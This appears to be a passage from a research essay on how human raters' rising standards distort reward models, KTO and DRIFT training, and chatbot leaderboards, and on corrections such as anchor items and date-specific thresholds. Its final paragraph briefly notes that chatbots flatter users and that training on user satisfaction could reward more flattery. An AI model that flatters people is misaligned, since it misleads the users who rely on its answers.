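Companies can measure a rater's consistency by secretly repeating items the rater has already judged. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a study of the phrase "rather than", which has become about seven times as frequent in papers on language technology since 2019. Two of the researchers, both experienced reviewers, labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying or legitimate, without knowing which year each came from. In each of two batches, 40 items from early in each annotator's list appeared again later. One annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeated items (76%), and the other to 67 (84%).

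The annotators would have kept most of their labels even with no stable view of what was annoying, because they found only about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying and almost none of the 2019 ones. Someone who called a random tenth of the items annoying on each reading would keep 82% of their labels by chance. Those rates also don't show whether the labels that changed mostly became harsher, as we would expect from habit.

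The repeats came within a single batch, far too soon to reveal a habit that takes months to form. The annotators were also unpaid and were judging a phrase in other people's papers, which is very different from rating a chatbot's answers for money. One of them reported reading more closely after seeing so many examples, but that need not mean their expectations rose. As one useful precaution, the researchers kept some 2019 papers in the second batch because people may widen a category when examples of it become rare.

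Side-by-side choices can be unstable too. Ten participants in the study of chatbots' memory returned after three days and judged the same pairs of answers again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Slight preferences were less consistent than strong ones, so the researchers used only the strong ones to test models.

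Three days is too short for much habit to form, so most of these reversals must have another cause. A company that re-tests its raters after a year should expect many labels to differ even if the raters' standards haven't changed. To detect drift, it would need to count the changes in each direction. Suppose 100 of 500 verdicts change. If 50 go from acceptable to unacceptable and 50 go the other way, the raters are inconsistent but no stricter. If 80 go from acceptable to unacceptable and only 20 go the other way, the raters have become stricter.

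### Three claims about experts

Three claims are easily confused: that experts' standards do not drift, that they drift less than volunteers' standards, and that they drift for other reasons. The evidence for these claims differs a great deal.

Experts can drift. The classroom observers did so for nearly two years, and the Finnish examiners became slightly more lenient with experience. The studies of exam marking support only the claim that large groups of closely monitored markers drift little on average when the quality of the work they mark stays about the same.

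It is unknown whether experts drift less than volunteers. Written criteria and hidden checks are good reasons to expect that they do, but heavy exposure to new models is a reason to expect that they drift more. The available figures can't settle the question because half a mark on a writing task isn't comparable to a rise of 1.71 percentage points a month in Arena's "both are bad" votes. A fair comparison would have both groups judge the same answers over the same months.

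There is good evidence that experts' judgements change for reasons other than getting used to better work. Markers move towards an expert panel's standard or towards one another, and annotators learn to notice more. But in most of these studies quality was not rising quickly, so there was little chance to observe the effect of getting used to it. We can't tell from them how the same people's judgements would change over a year of rating rapidly improving chatbots.

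A brief search found no study in which paid raters re-rated the same model outputs over several months. Chen and colleagues write that earlier research had not examined whether judges of AI models change, and they suggest asking panels to rate a fixed set of answers at intervals. Until someone does this with paid raters, there is no direct evidence that the labels companies buy drift at Arena's rate, or that they are stable.

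The study would need to be large only if the drift is small. Suppose paid raters reject 17% of a fixed set of answers today. If their standards rose as fast as those of Arena's voters, they would reject about 27% six months later, and about 270 judgements on each date would usually be enough to detect the change. If checks and written criteria cut the drift to a fifth of that, the study would need about 5,800 judgements on each date, and more if only a few raters supplied them. A company that rechecked 300 labels and saw no change could probably rule out drift at Arena's pace, but not slower drift.

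## Consequences for reward models and leaderboards, and how to correct the drift

A company that trains only on choices between two answers may not need to know whether its raters have become stricter, because a rater's strictness applies equally to both answers. But strictness does affect training on verdicts about single answers, such as thumbs up or thumbs down.

### Pooling old and new verdicts

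Suppose a rater accepts an answer of quality q with probability

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q − h)))

where h is the rater's reference level. Last year's answers had a quality of 0, and raters judged them with h at 0. This year's answers have a quality of 1, but h has also risen to 1. Raters accept half the answers in both years. A reward model that learns to predict acceptance from the pooled verdicts will therefore give old and new answers the same score. Raters who saw them side by side would choose the new one 73% of the time.

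| Answers | Quality | Reference level | Share accepted | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| This year's | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| This year's, if standards had not risen | 1 | 0 | 73% | 1 |
| This year's, from a company that improved half as much | 0.5 | 1 | 38% | −0.5 |

The company in the last row has a bigger problem. Its model improved, but acceptance fell because raters' standards rose with the best models on the market. Its reward model will score the better answers below the worse ones, and training will make the chatbot behave more like it did last year.

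If raters only partly get used to better answers, the reward model learns part of the difference. With α at 0.6, raters accept 60% of this year's answers, and the reward model learns a difference of 0.4 instead of 1.

Real answers from different years also overlap in quality, but the overlap doesn't help much. Suppose 10% of last year's answers were already as good as this year's typical answer, and 10% of this year's are as poor as last year's typical answer. Last year's raters accept the better answers 73% of the time and the poorer ones 50% of the time. This year's stricter raters accept them 50% and 27% of the time. Within each year, these rates imply the full difference of 1. But this year's raters judged most of the better answers, so the pooled acceptance rates are 52% and 48%, and the learned difference is only 0.18.

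Training on pairs avoids this only if a rater compared the two answers directly. Lambert describes a simple way of turning scores into pairs by matching the highest-scored answer to a prompt with a lower-scored one. Suppose one rater gave an old answer 4 out of 5 in 2024, and another gave a better answer 3 out of 5 in 2026. The resulting pair would record a preference for the old answer, although no rater saw the two together.

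### Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) trains a chatbot on verdicts about single answers, without a separate reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues point out in *KTO* (2024) that such verdicts are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons between answers. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on the method to train models that write code.

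KTO borrows the idea of a reference point from Kahneman and Tversky's work on gambles, and its reference point moves during training. It might therefore seem to correct for raters' rising standards, but it doesn't. For each answer, KTO computes

r = log(probability under the model in training / probability under its starting version)

so r is positive if training has made the answer more likely. It then compares r with the reference point, z:

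- value of an accepted answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r − z)))
- value of a rejected answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(z − r)))

Training raises these values by making accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The constant β, usually about 0.1, controls how quickly the effect levels off. The reference point z measures how far the model has moved from its starting version. If training makes accepted answers more likely in a crude way that affects all answers, z rises too and the values don't increase.

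So z depends on the model and contains no information about the raters. A rater whose standard has risen rejects some answers they would once have accepted, and that changes the labels before KTO computes anything. With the default settings, an acceptance pushes an answer's probability up as strongly as a rejection pushes it down. If raters accept a certain kind of answer 60% of the time one year and 40% the next, the first year's labels make that kind of answer more likely and the second year's make it less likely. In the example with qualities of 0 and 1, raters accept half the answers in both years, so the labels don't lead KTO to favour the better ones.

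Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the rarer verdict extra weight. That wouldn't help in this example, because each year already has as many acceptances as rejections.

Another feature of KTO offers a little protection, since verdicts that strongly contradict what the model has already learned have almost no effect on training. Some outdated acceptances of very poor answers might therefore have little influence. But a moderate rise in standards mostly changes verdicts on borderline answers, where r is probably less extreme. KTO also cannot distinguish an outdated verdict from a correct one that is hard to learn, and Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that both may have little effect on training.

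In experiments on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a chatbot on pairs of answers. The experiments did not test KTO under drift, because Ethayarajh and colleagues made their accept-or-reject labels by splitting up pairs, counting the preferred answer as accepted and the other as rejected. Since these labels began as comparisons, any difference in strictness had already cancelled out.

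One suggestion for scores is to count everything above some threshold as accepted. Drift would do the most damage here. With a threshold of 3.5 out of 5, an answer that earned a 4 in 2024 and a 3 in 2026 would switch from accepted to rejected.

### Learning from complaints

Only 1% to 3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback, according to Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, but many complain in the course of a conversation. Their method uses those complaints. (DRIFT is an acronym and has nothing to do with rater drift.) It has three steps:

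1. Find answers that users were unhappy with.
2. Have the current model write a new answer to the same request, with the user's complaint and an instruction to improve included in the prompt.
3. Train the model with DPO to prefer the new answer to the old one, then repeat from step 2 with the updated model.

Wang and colleagues used 88,920 real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4 had labelled users as dissatisfied in about 12% of them and satisfied in about 5%, using criteria it derived from conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. After two rounds of training, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.7 on a test built from real users' requests, up from 48.7.

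DRIFT turns an absolute judgement, the user's complaint, into a comparison that no person has made. Stricter users would complain more often, which would add pairs to the data but wouldn't reverse the label on any existing pair. In that respect, DRIFT is less exposed to rising standards than KTO.

DRIFT may mislabel the new pairs. Suppose the current model's answers range evenly in quality from 50 to 70. While users complain only about answers below 40, every new answer is better than the one it replaces. Once they also complain about answers of 60, half the replacements for those answers will be worse than the originals, but DRIFT will still label them as better. Including the complaint in the prompt should improve the replacements, although Wang and colleagues found that the method worked nearly as well without it. Their theoretical guarantee depends on the new answer being clearly better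 in a fair share of cases. As users become harder to please, a developer would need to check that this is still true, for instance by having raters compare a sample of the pairs.

### Praise that depends on progress

Robotics researchers ran into a similar problem before chatbots were common. People who train a robot or a simulated animal with praise and criticism seem to judge each action against what the learner usually does.

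MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this by asking Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to teach a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, the worker set a slider between −50 and 50, with labels that ranged from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. The first two walks differed between groups. On the third, every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary.

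| First two walks | Mean feedback on the first step of the third walk | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (straight through the green squares) | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright (same route as the third walk) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (shortest permitted route) | −10.8 | −18 |

Workers tended to praise the step if the dog had behaved badly before and to criticize it otherwise. The praise would make sense if workers judged the step against the dog's past behaviour. In that case, they should also have been harshest on the dog that had been good, but feedback from the two groups that tended to criticize did not differ significantly.

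Unlike ordinary raters, the workers also knew how well trained the dog was supposed to be and were trying to teach it. Professional animal trainers deliberately reward a mediocre action while it is an improvement and stop once the animal can do better. The experiment therefore shows that people's feedback can depend on a learner's progress, but it doesn't show that their standards rose, because the workers may have been using the same technique.

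Scores from a rater whose standard rises need not mislead a learner. Suppose a chatbot gives answer A half the time and answer B half the time, and a rater scores A at 8 and B at 4. A common training rule makes each answer more likely in proportion to its score. Both scores are positive, but the probabilities must add up to 1, so they can't both rise. The change in each probability therefore depends on how far the answer's score is from the average of 6, which is +2 for A and −2 for B. If the rater's standard rises by 10, the scores become −2 and −6 and the average becomes −4. The differences are still +2 and −2, so A's probability rises by the same amount as before.

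The rater can subtract any baseline that doesn't depend on which answer the chatbot gave, a condition that loss aversion would violate. MacGlashan and colleagues used this result to design COACH, a method that learns from feedback about improvement. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) later proved that a variant of COACH also settles on a stable behaviour when it learns from such feedback.

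COACH uses each piece of feedback immediately, while the rater's baseline is still current. A learner that stores feedback as a permanent record of an action's worth misjudges actions once that baseline shifts. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. As MacGlashan and colleagues explain, a trainer who rewards improvement will praise the middle action while the learner is still choosing the worst one, and criticize it once the learner has found the best. Here the feedback would be +5 and then −5. A learner that averaged the two would rate the middle action at 0, although it is worth 5 and the trainer's current feedback is −5.

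In simulation, COACH did best when the feedback measured improvement. TAMER, an earlier method that, unlike COACH, treats feedback as a fixed score, made no progress in 29% of those runs, even after 100 attempts at the task. When each action earned the same feedback every time, TAMER did slightly better than COACH.

In a test with a real robot, the trainer taught the robot to stay still near a ball by giving many rewards in quick succession. When the robot later stayed still correctly and received a single reward, it responded by driving forward. TAMER had recorded a high value for staying, and the single reward was below it, so TAMER lowered that value.

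A reward model trained on stored scores resembles TAMER more than COACH. If raters gave a certain kind of answer 5 out of 5 two years ago and give it 4 now, the new 4s will lower the model's predicted score for such answers, even if 4 is the highest score today's raters give any answer.

### Old labels on old answers

Using labels quickly also guards against staleness. For example, a reward model might learn from answers of 50 to 300 words, among which raters usually preferred the longer ones. Even if all the labels are right, the reward model may score 900-word answers very highly when the chatbot starts writing them, because its training data included no answers that were too long. Training will then make the chatbot's answers even longer.

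Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied the usual remedy of repeatedly collecting new labels and retraining, as Meta did for *Llama 2*. Over four rounds with a small chatbot and 1,000 prompts a round, their reward models became harder to exploit each time, though most of the gains came in the first three rounds.

They also compared ways of handling the older comparisons. Keeping all of them worked much better than using only the latest round or a sample from every round. But a large reward model replaced the human raters, and it applied the same standard throughout. The experiment therefore supports pooling comparisons when the answers change but the raters' standards stay the same. The result should also apply to human comparisons if the raters have only become stricter, but it may not if their tastes have changed or if the labels are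 judgments of single answers.

Lambert's practical reason for collecting labels on current outputs is that each model has its own writing patterns, so comparisons between answers from a closely related model are more useful for training. He adds that the need for such data is widely assumed but not well documented. Wang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from a test of a rival method, which keeps reusing the same answers that had satisfied users as its good examples. With this method, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 48.7 to 37.9 over two rounds, which they attribute to those answers becoming stale.

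Labeling the newest model's answers keeps preference data from going stale, but it makes rater drift harder to detect. If a company labels only those answers, this year's raters never judge last year's answers. Answer quality and rater standards then change together, as in the first example, and nobody can separate their effects afterwards.

### Leaderboards

Rising standards shouldn't change the order of models on a leaderboard. They can change the gaps between models, though, if the leaderboard counts a vote against both answers as half a win for each model, as Chen and colleagues do.

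Suppose the stronger of two models wins 66.7% of decisive votes, and the other votes are ties or rejections of both answers. Voters then become stricter, and the share of votes that are decisive falls from 65% to 50%.

| | 65% decisive | 50% decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model's score, with other votes as half-wins | 61% | 58% |
| Rating gap with half-wins | 77 points | 59 points |
| Rating gap from decisive votes alone | 121 points | 121 points |

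The stronger model's lead shrinks by almost a quarter, even though nobody has changed their mind about which answers are better. Someone following the ratings might think the weaker model's developer was catching up.

The gaps may shrink unevenly. Rejections rose faster for pairs of open models than for dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions, so the open models' ratings would bunch together more.

The opposite can also happen. Gostev's figures show that voters have rejected both answers less often since reasoning models arrived. If the decisive share rose from 65% to 75%, the 77-point gap would grow to 89 points.

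Arena may now treat these votes differently in its official rankings, so the calculation can't show how much the published gaps have changed. It does suggest that a leaderboard should publish how it counts votes that reject both answers and what share of all votes they make up. Leaving those votes out would prevent the compression in this example but would also discard information about prompts that both models handle badly.

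### Recording the date

The cheapest correction is to store the date with each label. A developer can then let the reward model learn a separate threshold for each period:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score − threshold for that period)))

In the example where the two years' answers overlap in quality, this recovers the full difference of 1. Raters in each year accepted better answers more often than poorer ones, and the separate thresholds account for the change in strictness between the years.

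If the old and new answers don't overlap, knowing the date of each label is not enough to separate a change in quality from a change in raters' standards. Suppose all the old answers have a quality of 0, all the new ones have a quality of 1, and raters accept 50% of the new ones this year. Giving the new answers a score of 1 with a threshold of 1 predicts that rate just as well as a score of 0 with a threshold of 0. To tell these apart, the developer needs raters to judge some of the same answers in both years.

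### Anchor items

An *anchor item* is a fixed output that raters judge again in each period. Using a set of them to correct a drift takes several steps:

1. Save a few hundred prompts with their answers, covering a wide range of quality.
2. Mix them into the raters' ordinary work without marking them.
3. Compare the share that raters accept with the share they accepted in the first period.
4. Convert the difference into a change in the reference level.
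5. Add that change back to the scores of the new answers.

Suppose raters accepted 50% of the anchor items last year and accept 27% this year. By the acceptance formula, the reference level has risen by 1. Raters accept 50% of this year's new answers, but by last year's standard they would have accepted 73%, so the model has improved even though its raw acceptance rate is flat.

Step 4 matters because percentages have a ceiling. The anchor items' acceptance rate fell by 23 points, and adding 23 points to the new answers' 50% happens to give the right result, 73%. If raters had accepted 90% of the new answers, the same addition would give 113%. Using the reference level instead gives 96%.

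Chen and colleagues showed that a similar correction, with other frozen models as the reference, removes most of the drift on Arena. Saved answers would be a stricter reference because frozen models still receive new prompts every month.

Anchor items become less useful over time, however. If the reference level rises by 1 each year, raters will accept 50% of these items in the first year, then 27%, 12% and 5%. Once raters reject nearly everything, a further rise in standards will barely change the acceptance rate. The developer should therefore add better items each year and have the same raters judge the old and new sets together for a while, so that the new set can replace the old one.

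Small anchor sets also give imprecise estimates. With 300 verdicts on each date and an acceptance rate near 50%, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 8 points. A single correction assumes that raters have become stricter by the same amount on everything they judge. A developer who suspects otherwise needs separate anchor items for, say, code and creative writing.

### Rescoring old answers

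A company that never set up anchor items can still have today's raters judge a sample of old answers. Testing organizations do this when they reuse an exam question. They have the second exam's markers rescore papers from the first exam and compare the new marks with the originals.

Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) explain in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that the way papers are sampled for re-marking can make marking appear to drift when it hasn't. Testing organizations often choose the papers by their original marks, then analyse the results as if they had chosen at random. Both usual checks, the share of identical marks and a test of the difference in means, can then be misleading.

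Suppose raters accepted 800 of 1,000 answers in 2024. Today's raters are just as strict, but people are inconsistent, so they would reject 80 of those 800 and accept 80 of the other 200. The total would still be 800. The company doesn't rescore all the answers, and what it finds depends on which ones it picks:

| Answers rescored | Accepted in 2024 | Accepted today | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
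| 100 that raters had accepted | 100% | 90% | Stricter |
| 100 accepted and 100 rejected | 50% | 65% | More lenient |
| The same 200, reweighted | 80% | 80% | None |

The last row weights the accepted answers at 80% and the rejected ones at 20%, their shares of the original 1,000. Today's rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. Donoghue and colleagues recommend caution even after reweighting, because the usual significance tests may still be wrong. They add that the problem also arises when software did some of the scoring, so it would affect a company that checks an AI judge's old verdicts against human ones.

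### Asking two questions

Chen and colleagues suggest asking raters both which answer is better and whether each one is acceptable. At present, a voter who thinks one answer is slightly better but both are inadequate can record only one of those opinions. The preferences could then be used to train reward models and rank chatbots, while the acceptability judgments would show how standards were changing. Comparisons would no longer drop out of the ranking when raters became stricter.

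The extra questions take time, which matters more to a volunteer than to a paid rater. Forced choices also add noise, because people choose more or less at random between two equally good answers, but this shouldn't favour either model over many votes. Judgments of whether an answer is acceptable would be less reliable, because an answer may look worse beside a much better one than it would alone. A developer could check for this by showing some raters only one answer.

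### Models that allow for change

Another approach is to build a model that expects people's preferences to change. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) designed one that learns which of several chatbots' answers a particular user will like.

Many such systems handle change by gradually forgetting all their old data. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy argue that this wastes information, because people usually change in some respects and not in others. For example, someone who used to like long answers may now prefer short ones but still like a formal tone. PEARL tracks a confidence level for each feature of an answer. When a prediction is unusually wrong, it lowers the confidence for the features involved, then tries more varied answers until its predictions improve.

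The researchers tested PEARL on PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings mentioned earlier, with 1,500 users and 21 language models. PEARL beat a system that always picked the answer it expected the user to like most by 4 percentage points, and systems that forget everything at the same rate by 3 to 10 points. The researchers created the preference changes themselves by altering some users' tastes partway through, so the test shows that PEARL can recover from that kind of change, but it doesn't show that real users change that way.

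PEARL is also built to adapt to users, not to measure how much their scoring has changed. If someone began to score every answer 10 points lower, PEARL would learn to predict lower scores and would probably keep choosing the same answers. That is fine for choosing answers, but a company couldn't use the scores to tell whether its models had improved.

A system that reacts quickly may also treat raters' inconsistency as a change in their standards. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The analysis covers 404 people who took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons were repeated twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the decision was hard.

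Some participants seemed to be changing how they decided, for example by considering fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. For people whose choices were unstable, models trained on their earlier answers became less accurate over time. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a change that comes from reflection but not one that comes from tiredness, though choices alone often don't show which caused the change.

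### When the new standard is the right one

For some purposes, raters' higher standards should be kept, although the discussion so far treats them as an error to remove. A company sells its chatbot to people with current expectations, who may now find an answer inadequate even if they would have liked it in 2023. If the company corrected its labels back to the 2023 standard, it could end up training the chatbot to give answers that these customers dislike.

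Chen and colleagues accept this point and recommend that platforms report both measures. In the anchor example, the company would report that raters accept 50% of its answers today, the same as last year, and that they would have accepted 73% by last year's standard. Product managers need the first figure to see that customers are no happier, and researchers need the second to see that their work improved the model.

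A training team has to pick one standard for all its labels. It can choose the current one and use the same anchor items to convert the old labels. Raters accepted 50% of last year's answers at the time, but based on the anchor items, they would accept 27% now. Converting the labels lets the team keep last year's data and still train for this year's users, and the reward model will learn that the new answers are better. The team should not pool the labels without converting them, because the pooled labels would match neither year's standard.

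The choice is harder when chatbots have partly shaped people's standards. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that models influence the preferences of the people who use them, so widespread training on user feedback could make tastes more alike. If users have come to expect flattery because chatbots flatter them, scoring models by current user satisfaction will reward more of it. A developer might reasonably follow users' rising expectations of speed or clarity while keeping a fixed standard for the accuracy of medical advice.
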